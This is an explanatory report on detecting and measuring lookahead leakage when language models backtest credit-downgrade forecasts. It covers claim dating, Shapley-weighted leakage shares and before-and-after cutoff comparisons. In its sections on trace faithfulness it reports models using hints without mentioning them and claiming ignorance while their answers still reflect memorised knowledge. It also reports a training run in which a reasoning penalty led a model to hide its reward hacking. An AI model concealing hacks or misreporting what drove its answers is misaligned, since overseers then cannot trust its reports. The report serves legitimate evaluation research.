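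The lender should check the payload before attributing the fact to the model's memory, because it may have come from a later note in an analyst's file. The lender should also check that the event happened. On the 827 questions that no model could have memorised, Zhang and colleagues still measured a little apparent leakage without search. They attribute it to invented claims, such as a made-up policy announcement dated after the as-of date.

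Some traces show that the model recognises the case. If the model reads a masked transcript and writes "this is probably AMD's call from May 2015", the mask has failed for that record. The lender should count the record as recognised, though the remark doesn't show that the model used the outcome. If the payload includes the firm's name, recognising the firm isn't evidence that the model used outside knowledge. A remark that this was the firm's last call before its downgrade would still be proof that the model recalled the outcome.

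### Dating each claim

A long trace can mix permitted and later information, so the lender needs a consistent way to read it. The following procedure is based on the one that Zhang and colleagues developed:

1. Save the trace with its forecast and split it into claims. Each claim should make a single assertion and be understandable without the rest of the trace.
2. Use outside sources to find the earliest date on which the public could have known each claim.
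3. Flag every claim with a date later than the as-of date.
4. Ask for a new forecast without the flagged claims and see whether it changes.

The second step needs outside sources because a model can give a later event an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues describe a forecast as of 1 September 2018 on whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla. Qwen3.5-35B dated his settlement with the US securities regulator to late August, but it came on 29 September. Three of the seven claims in the trace had this error, and a tester who trusted the model's dates would have passed all three.

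Information in a trace, like the figures in the payload, should be dated by when it was published. Apple published its 2019 results on 30 October, so a trace that used them for a forecast as of 24 October would contain a leak.

To save time, Zhang and colleagues sort claims into nine categories and look up dates for only five of them. They treat definitions and stable facts as safe, and the outcome and its consequences as leaked. This settles 30% to 50% of claims without a search. In their example, however, Musk's tweet and the start of the regulator's investigation fall into the category for timeless definitions. Both events came before the as-of date, but if a later event ended up in that category, nobody would check its date. The lender should look up the date of every event.

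The lender cannot edit the reasoning inside a hosted model, so for the fourth step it can start a new conversation, supply the list of claims instead of the transcript, and ask for a forecast based only on those claims. It should do this several times with the full list and several times without the flagged claims.

### Measuring the influence of leaked claims

Removing claims one at a time can be misleading. If a trace mentions both that air travel collapsed and that airlines grounded their fleets, the forecast may barely change when the lender removes either claim, because the other one remains. Zhang and colleagues handle this with Shapley values, which average a claim's effect over every order in which the claims could be added. The Shapley value of claim i is

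φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of claims, and the sum covers every set S of claims that does not include claim i. |S| is the number of claims in S, and v(S) is the model's forecast when given only those claims. Zhang and colleagues use a normalised score for v, but a probability works the same way.

They then calculate the leaked claims' share of the total influence, which they call the Shapley-weighted Decision-Critical Leakage Rate, or Shapley-DCLR:

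Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 for a flagged claim and 0 for any other.

Suppose the trace for an airline's call in October 2019 contains three claims:

- A: Debt was five times annual earnings in June 2019.
- B: The company renewed its main credit line in September 2019.
- C: Air travel collapsed in the spring of 2020.

Only C is later than the call. The lender asks for a forecast with each possible set of claims:

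| Claims supplied | Probability of a downgrade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.22 |
| B | 0.07 |
| C | 0.52 |
| A and B | 0.16 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.43 |
| A, B and C | 0.61 |

Three claims can be added in six orders. C comes first in two of them and raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.52. It comes last in two others and raises it from 0.16 to 0.61. In the remaining two, it follows A alone (0.22 to 0.70) or B alone (0.07 to 0.43). Its Shapley value is therefore

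(2 × 0.42 + 2 × 0.45 + 0.48 + 0.36) / 6 = 0.43.

The same calculation gives 0.145 for A and −0.065 for B. The three values add up to 0.51, the difference between the forecasts with all the claims and with none. The leaked share is

0.43 / (0.145 + 0.065 + 0.43) ≈ 0.67.

About two-thirds of the claims' influence on this forecast came from later information. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's accuracy came from leakage, because the leaked claim made the forecast worse if the airline kept its rating.

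The measure can also be unreliable if the model that produces the eight forecasts has memorized the downgrade. It might then give 0.60 with no claims and 0.61 with all three, which would leave almost no influence to divide and make the ratio depend on tiny differences. The lender should always report the forecast without any claims, because a value far above the ordinary downgrade rate is a warning that the model may have memorized the outcome.

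The number of forecasts needed rises from eight for a trace with three claims to 256 for one with eight. For longer traces, Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample of up to 1,200 sets. The lender can avoid most of this work by running the calculation only on traces with flagged claims, because the leaked share of any other trace is always zero.

### Results on 2,769 questions

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to the 827 questions from after the models' cutoffs and to 1,942 older ones from forecasting tournaments. The older questions had all resolved before the cutoffs, so the models could have memorised the outcomes. Each model forecast them in four ways:

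- With a date instruction, the model received only an order to use nothing from after the as-of date.
- With self-correction, a model also checked the claims and asked for a new answer if it found later information.
- With filtered search, the model received search results with a date filter, but nobody checked its claims.
- TimeSPEC combined filtered search with claim checking.

In TimeSPEC, the model first searches and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A second step extracts the claims and looks up any doubtful dates. If some claims date from after the cutoff, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. The model then makes its final forecast from a request that contains only the question and the claims that passed.

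For the older questions, the table gives the leaked share of influence followed by the Brier score:

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Self-correction | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

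When models were given only the date instruction, the leaked share was five to nine times higher on these questions than on the newer ones, so the measure rises when models have information to recall. TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% compared with filtered search, and the Brier score worsened by at most 0.015.

A low share is not evidence that a model remembers little, though. Claude Sonnet 4 could have learned the outcome of any of the 1,942 questions, yet only 1.0% of the influence in its traces came from later claims, and checking the claims left its score almost unchanged. Either it made little use of what it remembered, or it used what it remembered without writing it down. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

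Unaudited knowledge could still influence TimeSPEC's final answer, because the model that makes the final forecast has the same weights as before. Zhang and colleagues write that it cannot, but they acknowledge in their limitations that the leaked information is blocked but not removed.

Their tests on three other tasks, all with Qwen3.5-35B, show why this matters. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale:

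| Task | Date instruction: leaked share, score | TimeSPEC: leaked share, score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks, December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0%, 0.704 | 12.2%, 0.613 |
| Estimating basketball players' salaries | 58.5%, 0.635 | 12.8%, 0.695 |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 11.7%, 0.815 | 5.9%, 0.818 |

When the model had only the date instruction, the most influential claim in its salary predictions was leaked information in 70.8% of cases. The leaked information was typically the contract the model was supposed to predict, or a similar deal from the same period. TimeSPEC improved the score because it also found useful older evidence, but it made hardly any difference on court rulings.

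For stocks, the score of 0.613 may well still partly reflect memory. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.704 to 0.613 as the removal of contamination, and describe the new score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. But the untrained Qwen models in Zhang and Stadie's stock tests did no better than chance (0.5) when they could not draw on memorized returns.

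In one of their cases, the model had to rank five health-care companies, as of 1 December 2019, by their returns over the next six months. It ranked all five correctly, with the vaccine maker Moderna first. Five of the nine claims in its trace were leaks, including the pandemic itself, and they accounted for 55.7% of the influence. Self-correction removed the three most obvious leaks and reduced the leaked share to 30.5%, but the model still ranked Moderna first and swapped only two neighbouring companies.

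### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Many backtests rely on an instruction such as "use only information available before 24 October 2019". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether such an instruction makes a model forecast as if it didn't know the outcomes.

Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 276 resolved after the latest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest before the earliest. The models answered with and without an instruction to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, and with and without written reasoning. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups of questions.

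When the models answered directly, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder for models to ignore.

Asking for written reasoning did not help once the instruction was in place:

| With the instruction | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
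|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap, direct answer | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap, written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Traces without later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |

Almost all of the traces on the older questions looked compliant, and the few that did not are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the 1.8% of forecasts with visible leaks had all improved from 0.25, the score for a coin toss, to a perfect 0, the average score would have fallen by only 0.0045.

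GPT-4o checked the traces and might have missed some leaks. Its verdicts on later information matched those of human readers for 94% of a sample of 36 traces. The sample is small, but GPT-4o would have had to miss a great many leaks to explain a gap of this size.

The larger gap for reasoning models is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning taught these models to write plausible reasons for answers they already remembered, but did not test this explanation. The group they compare these models with includes two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also presents as reasoning models.

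A more serious objection is that part of the gap could exist even if the model had memorised no outcomes. The older questions resolved before April 2024 and the newer ones after January 2025. Its training data covered the earlier period, so the model would have more information about the circumstances of the older questions. The newer questions also lie further from January 2023, so a forecaster using only information available at that date would find them harder.

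Li and colleagues reply that human forecasters found both groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks of each question. But the forecasters could read current news, while the models had no news from the later period. Li and colleagues also compare two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after those questions, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. The two scored similarly on questions that neither could have memorised. This rules out question difficulty as the cause, but DeepSeek's training data also included several more months of ordinary background information, so recency could still contribute.

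The study's best evidence is the timing of the change. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually, so an abrupt change at each model's own cutoff suggests the models had memorised outcomes. But these are quarterly averages for only two models. The study gives good reason to think the instruction fails, but the remaining 52% is not an estimate of how much memory contributed. Any comparison of records from before and after a cutoff has this problem, including one the lender might use to estimate inflation.

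### What a model says it knows

A model can also deny knowledge that affects its answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who knew little about a subject. They paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt told the model that its character had never heard of the item.

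Lee and colleagues asked characters played by two models whether they knew real items, using 96 questions per model that covered 24 items. The characters never claimed to know one. But in a separate experiment with five models and the same instruction, real items with a good reputation received ratings 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for every model.

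For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was only 0.08 points, not clearly different from zero, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Real items scored 0.36 points lower than invented ones when the question concerned a product's known hazard, but 0.44 points higher when it concerned a company or organisation, perhaps because people trust a familiar name somewhat even when the facts are unfavourable. Leakage could likewise have opposite effects that cancel out in the lender's average.

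The study measured opinions, not reasoning traces. The invented names might also have sounded less appealing than the real ones, although Lee and colleagues tried to match them. Still, the study gives the lender a good reason not to accept a sentence such as "I have no knowledge of what happened to this company" as evidence, because the model may have written it only to comply with the instruction.

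### Whether the trace reflects what drove the answer

Traces are limited evidence because models don't reliably write down what influenced them. Researchers can test a model's trace by adding an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. Li and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025), which found that reasoning models frequently use hints without mentioning them.

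Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on three hosted models with 100 medical exam questions. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
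| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

The models got at most 14% of the questions wrong without a hint, so the hint must have changed most of these answers. Someone who read only ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would nearly always have missed the hint's influence. Afolabi and colleagues used a text pattern to search for mentions of the hint, so they may have overlooked subtle ones.

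A hint differs from a memorised outcome because it is visible in the prompt and the model may treat it as an instruction. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can omit the main reason for an answer. A memorised outcome would be harder to detect than a hint because the tester doesn't know it is there.

In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one step of a model's reasoning at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they take as a sign that the written reasoning often does not determine the answer. But the other steps may still have influenced the answer, because the models could have worked out the missing step again or had other sufficient reasons for the same answer. So if the lender removes a flagged claim and the forecast does not change, that is weak evidence that the claim had no influence.

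The lender can get more information by changing a claim in the trace instead of deleting it. For example, it might change a debt ratio from five to two and leave the rest alone. If the model then generates the same conclusion about debt, that conclusion did not depend on the ratio stated in the trace.

Training can also make traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks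 the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's wider approach to the model's safety.

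The result matters for backtests because a developer could similarly train a model to respect as-of dates by penalising later facts in its traces. The model might then use fewer later facts, or it might keep using them without writing them down. Zhang and Stadie's TEMPO carries this risk because it bases part of its reward on the dates of written claims. The lender usually can't find out what a hosted model's training penalised.

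### What hosted models return

The lender may not be able to read the full reasoning at all. The three largest providers return summaries:

- Anthropic's *Thinking* page explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty unless the request sets `display` to `"summarized"`.
- OpenAI's *Reasoning models* page explains that the interface does not expose raw reasoning. A request has to ask for a summary with the `summary` parameter, and some organisations must verify their identity first.
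- Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes "thought summaries", which the request turns on by setting `includeThoughts` to true.

A summary can omit the sentence that would have proved leakage. If the model wrote that an agency had downgraded an airline in April 2020, the summary might mention only concern about the airline's debts. The summarising model may also add a date or detail from its own later knowledge that was not in the original. This is probably rare, but it makes a later fact in a summary slightly weaker evidence than one in the raw reasoning. The lender can rerun the record a few times to see whether the fact reappears.

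Reasoning text can be missing for several reasons. With Anthropic's models, an empty field means the request did not ask for the summary, while a missing block may mean the model skipped the reasoning because the task seemed simple. The lender should record which of these happened and count neither as a clean trace. OpenAI's responses also give the number of reasoning tokens. If the model used 4,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 150 words, the lender has seen very little of the reasoning.

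Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, might refuse a request to include their full reasoning in the answer. The lender can instead ask for a short list of facts that support the forecast, with a source date for each. Zhang and colleagues audited lists of this kind, so their method works on hosted models. But the model writes the list for a reader, and it may choose facts that look acceptable instead of those that most influenced its forecast.

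Even the raw text would not show everything the model does. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If the report is right, even more of the work behind a forecast could be missing from any text the lender can read.

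### A rule for using traces

If a reasoning trace contains a true and specific fact from after the as-of date that did not come from the payload, the lender should count it as leakage on that record. The lender should not treat the absence of such facts as evidence that the model forecast without memory.

Suppose the lender reads the summaries for all 1,000 records and finds later facts in 12. It can report that the model brought up later facts when making at least 12 of the forecasts. If it finds none, it can say that the model probably states later facts in fewer than about 0.3% of its summaries on records like these, but it still cannot say how often the model uses such facts.

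The lender also shouldn't change its prompt once it has started reading the traces. If it rewrites the prompt until no trace mentions a later event, it may only have found wording that stops the model from mentioning events it still remembers. Similarly, it shouldn't delete the 12 records and report the score on the other 988 as free of leakage, because that would remove only the cases where the model wrote down what it knew.

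## Estimating how much leakage raised the score

If 12 reasoning traces mention later facts, the lender knows that leakage happened but not how much it improved the average Brier score. Testers usually estimate this by comparing the model's score on records from before its training cutoff with its score on records from after it. If the model does better on the older records, they often attribute the difference to memory.

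### Why the before-and-after comparison fails

Zhang and Stadie tried this comparison on questions where memory could not have helped. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark built from forecasting sites. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, which left 332 to 767 per model. They measured how far each model's Brier score beat that of the crowd forecast recorded before the outcome, then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves.

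Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. If the stated cutoffs are right, none of the models could have memorised any of the outcomes, but an auditor using the standard comparison would have reported leakage in all four.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model's training data includes information on which governments and companies were in trouble just before its cutoff, and this helps more with questions that resolve two months later than with those that resolve a year later. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the shortest period after its cutoff and a gap of only 0.017. When they restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were still between 0.042 and 0.058, so this check is not decisive. A gradual change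 in the kinds of questions asked could also have contributed to the original gaps, and like recency, this explanation doesn't involve memory.

The comparison can also miss exposure to the source material. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models were on average 2.19 percentage points more accurate on questions from papers posted after their training cutoffs. When three of the models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, they were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate on the later papers.

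They conclude that rewriting the material made it harder for the models to recognise. Alternatively, having read a paper may never have helped much with the multi-step questions. In either case, equal scores before and after a cutoff do not show that the training data lacked the material.

### What scores alone can establish

Adding more records does not solve the problem, as Zhang and Stadie prove. Let m be the average Brier score measured on the old records, and m₀ the average score the model would have had from legitimate information alone. The inflation is B = m₀ − m. They assume that leakage never makes the expected score worse before the cutoff and has no effect after it, but they let the honest score change over time in any way. The scores then imply only that

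0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m.

The upper limit contains a 1 because that is the worst possible Brier score. The test data cannot narrow the range, since any value between m and 1 could be the score without leakage, with leakage accounting for the difference from m. Every such value is consistent with all the forecasts and outcomes in the test. More records would only measure m more precisely.

Suppose the lender's model scores 0.070 on the old calls and 0.080 on the clean ones. At least three accounts fit these scores:

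| What would explain the scores | Honest score on old calls | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The model had fresher background knowledge for the old calls | 0.070 | 0 |
| Honest forecasts would have done equally well on both sets | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| The old calls were harder to forecast | 0.088 | 0.018 |

The theorem's upper limit here is 0.93, which is far too high to be useful. The lender could reasonably assume that forecasts made without leakage would have been at least as good as a flat forecast of 0.1, which scores 0.090. The limit then drops to 0.020. But that is also the model's whole advantage over the flat forecast, so the lender still doesn't know whether any of the advantage is real.

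The lender needs information from outside the test to narrow the range further. Zhang and Stadie offer two sources: a date after which the model cannot have memorised outcomes, and a second model known to be free of leakage.

### A jump at the cutoff

Like the abrupt changes that Li and colleagues found at two models' own cutoffs, a sudden rise in error at the cutoff is evidence of leakage, since background knowledge goes out of date gradually. The formal method for measuring the rise is called regression discontinuity:

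1. Sort the questions by the date on which the outcome became known.
2. Adjust for difficulty, for example by subtracting the Brier score of a crowd forecast made at the time.
3. Fit one line to the errors in the months before the cutoff and another to those in the months after it.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.

Suppose the monthly averages, after adjusting for difficulty and adding back a constant, are as follows:

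| | Three months before | Two before | Last before | First after | Two after | Three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.180 |

Errors rise by 0.002 a month on both sides of the cutoff. The middle of each neighbouring month is half a month from the cutoff, so the lines reach the cutoff at 0.165 and 0.175, a jump of 0.010. Comparing the averages on the two sides would have given 0.178 − 0.162 = 0.016, because that difference also includes the gradual rise.

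The method assumes that the error would not jump at the cutoff without leakage. This assumption would fail if, for example, a rating agency changed its method that month. A tester can look for such problems by repeating the calculation at dates where no model has a cutoff, with wider and narrower windows, and with a model that has a different cutoff. Since developers state cutoffs only roughly, the tester should also try moving the assumed cutoff by a month or two.

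Two things can make the jump too small. Some events after the cutoff were practically settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls, so the model can legitimately forecast them well. The developer also may not have collected much text yet about events just before the cutoff.

Leakage can also make the jump too large by worsening forecasts on questions whose outcomes did not leak. Zhang and Stadie saw this when they applied the method to the twin models with planted outcomes. The jump was 0.052 in the twin that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the one that had not, but the true inflation, measured by comparing the twins question by question, averaged 0.024. The twin that had read the outcomes leaned towards "no", which worsened its score after the cutoff and so widened the jump. They therefore interpret a jump in a deployed model as the total effect of contamination at the boundary,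 not as the inflation on each question.

The jump also measures inflation only for records near the cutoff. To estimate it for older records, the tester would have to extend the leak-free error curve backwards from the clean side of the cutoff, and the result depends heavily on the curve chosen. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on programming problems, the estimates ranged from −0.105 to +0.172.

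Another problem for the lender is that its outcomes cover twelve months, so leakage fades out over a year instead of stopping on one date. For example, if a call took place six months before the cutoff, the training data can cover only the first half of the period in which a downgrade would count. The lender could ask about downgrades within one month of each call, but agencies downgrade fewer than 1% of its firms in a typical month, so a downgrade would follow only about eight of 1,000 calls.

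### A comparison with a clean model

The second method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model that cannot have memorised the outcomes of either the old or the new records. The control's change in score between the two sets is an estimate of how much the tested model would have changed without leakage:

B = change in the tested model's error − change in the control's error

| | Old records | New records | Change |
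|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Control | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.004 |

The estimated inflation is 0.010 − 0.004 = 0.006. The masking comparison described earlier has the same structure but uses masked payloads instead of a second model.

The control can be better or worse than the tested model overall, because constant differences cancel out. But the estimate assumes that, without leakage, both models' performance would change by the same amount between the two sets. The lender should also weight the new records to match the old ones by industry, firm size and rating, so that it compares similar records.

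#### When the control is too weak

The most likely failure is a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge. In the extreme case, the control forecasts 0.1 for every firm and scores 0.090 on both sets. Its score doesn't change, so the estimated inflation is 0.010, the same as the discredited before-and-after comparison would have given.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using questions that resolved before and after July 2025. The unadjusted gap was 0.060. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control, but 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is almost the whole gap. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't measure it precisely. On programming problems, using an older version of GPT-4 as the control for GPT-4o gave estimates of 0.145 to 0.168, although the two models' quarterly results were only weakly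 correlated (0.36 to 0.39).

If the control loses accuracy over time faster than the tested model would have done, the method subtracts too much and hides leakage.

#### How to check the control

The lender should choose the control model before calculating how much leakage raised the score, using records that are clean for every candidate. Zhang and Stadie compared the candidates' calibration and their scores on questions from different sources, then picked the candidate closest to the tested model. A second control should give a similar estimate, and an artificial cutoff at an irrelevant date should give an estimate near zero.

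They also measure how much the tested model's advantage over the control changes over time on records that are clean for both. If the advantage changes by s per month and the two sets are Δt months apart on average, the bias in the estimate is −s × Δt. In the lender's example, if the advantage shrinks by 0.0005 a month and the sets are eight months apart, this drift would account for 0.004 of the estimated 0.006, leaving 0.002.

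GPT-5 failed this check as a control for Qwen, even though it was chosen by a careful procedure. Qwen's advantage over GPT-5 fell by 0.0149 a month on clean questions. Over the 9.5 months between the two sets, a steady decline of that size would add about 0.14 to the estimate, which is seven times the estimate. Zhang and Stadie measured the decline months after the boundary and use it only to judge the direction of the bias.

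#### Controls for the calls from 2019

The lender needs a control trained only on text from before October 2019, which rules out current hosted models. Dated models such as *DatedGPT* are available, but comparing a dated version with the latest one probably overstates leakage somewhat. When the version trained on text through 2018 reads a headline from November 2019, it lacks ten months of news that a forecaster could legitimately have used.

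Dated models may also be too weak to use later knowledge. In ChronoGPT, another family of dated models, the latest model did not predict returns consistently better than the dated ones, but a strong model might still benefit from such knowledge.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a dated model's accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well one can forecast without leakage. The lender could report such a bound for its own task, but it could not treat the gap between that bound and the hosted model's score as inflation, because the hosted model is also more capable.

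### Why paraphrasing detects memory but does not measure it

A tester without a known cutoff or a clean control can still ask each question in several wordings. Zhang and Stadie average the model's probabilities over the wordings to reduce the effect of any one phrasing, then test whether the remaining errors are related to the forecasts. The statistic is the covariance of P and Y − P, where P is the average forecast and Y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1.

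Suppose an honest model would forecast 0.1 for every firm, and agencies downgrade one firm in ten. If memory pulls each forecast 20% of the way towards the outcome, downgraded firms get 0.28 and the others 0.08. The higher forecasts are still too low and the lower ones still too high, so the covariance is positive. The trouble is that a much stronger memory can give the same value:

| Pull towards the outcome | Forecast if downgraded | Forecast if not | Covariance | Inflation |
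|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.0144 | 0.0324 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.0144 | 0.0864 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.0900 |

A covariance of 0.0144 could therefore mean an inflation of 0.03 or 0.09. Perfect memory gives zero, the same as no memory at all.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect on the covariance. Language models often give probabilities that are too extreme, and in the twin experiment the raw covariance was negative even where Zhang and Stadie had planted the outcomes. The tester therefore has to correct the probabilities first, using records known to be clean. In a test of Qwen3.5 with eight wordings per question, one standard correction gave a significantly positive result (0.0100), but another gave a result that was not significant (0.0058). Zhang and Stadie had required in advance that the two corrections agree, so they treat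 the result only as suggestive.

A simpler test compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much this test misses. They fine-tuned four small open models on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four random seeds for each model. They then compared each model's change on these questions with its change on 100 others it had not been trained on.

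Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had not. A tester comparing the two wordings would find only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the gain (95% confidence interval 50% to 113%). For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the gain was slightly larger on the paraphrases, so the comparison would have been evidence against contamination.

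These leaks were deliberate, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact share may not apply to a large hosted model. For the lender, rewording the question will probably have an even smaller visible effect. A model that learned of a downgrade from the news did not learn it in the wording of the lender's question, so changing that wording should do little to stop the model from recalling it.

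### The smallest detectable effect

When an estimate of inflation is not significant, the lender needs to know how large an effect the test could have missed. By the rule used earlier, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of reaching significance when the effect is that large.

Suppose the lender compares its model with a control on 1,000 old and 200 clean records, and the difference between the two models' Brier scores on a record has a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is

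0.05 × √(1/1,000 + 1/200) ≈ 0.0039,

so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.011. With 10,000 old records it would still be 0.010. With 1,000 clean ones it would be 0.006. The lender should therefore spend its effort on collecting clean records.

The true standard error is probably larger, because the firms' outcomes are not independent. Zhang and Stadie handle a similar problem by resampling whole groups of questions, defined by source and month, instead of single questions. The lender could likewise resample groups of firms defined by industry and quarter.

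The lender should report the confidence interval too, because it shows the range of inflation compatible with the data. If the estimate is 0.006 with a standard error of 0.004, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.014, so there may be no inflation, or it may be as high as 0.014, which would be most of the model's advantage of 0.020.

Wu and colleagues ran a before-and-after test on the lender's own task, then repeated it with downgrades within three months instead of twelve to reduce the overlap between old outcomes and the period after the cutoff. In the repeated test, a one-standard-deviation increase in the unmasked score went with a 2.6-point increase in the probability of a downgrade after the cutoff. The association was 0.6 points weaker before the cutoff, but the difference was not significant. The standard error was about 0.9 points, so the smallest extra effect the test could reliably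 have detected was about 2.5 points, and leakage could have nearly doubled the association without being noticed. The test also assumes that without leakage the association would have been the same in both periods, which cannot be checked from the scores.

### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie applied their two methods to models that people use. In the first set of tests, they combined the methods by comparing each model's average advantage over a control in the 90 days before a date with its average advantage in the 90 days after. The controls were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are in January 2026. These controls may also have memorised many of the earlier outcomes, but their memory should not stop at any of the dates tested.

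The table gives the jump at each model's own cutoff, in units of the Brier score:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump | 95% confidence interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

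None of the jumps is significant, but the test could have missed leakage on the scale of that in the twin experiment. The planted outcomes there produced a jump of 0.052, which is below the smallest detectable effect for all four models.

They also compared five models with GPT-5 across July 2025:

| Model | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted for GPT-5 | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
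| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

No adjusted estimate is significantly positive. For Qwen, the test could not have reliably detected inflation even as large as the unadjusted gap. Qwen's developer gives the cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025. The comparison would not detect leakage that was equally strong in both periods.

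The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative. A mismatch with GPT-5 seems a more likely explanation than leakage that mostly made the models' predictions worse.

#### GPT-5.5 against archived forecasts

ForecastBench archives forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known. These forecasts are a better control than another model's backtest. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts by GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 on the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its cutoff than in the 90 days after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

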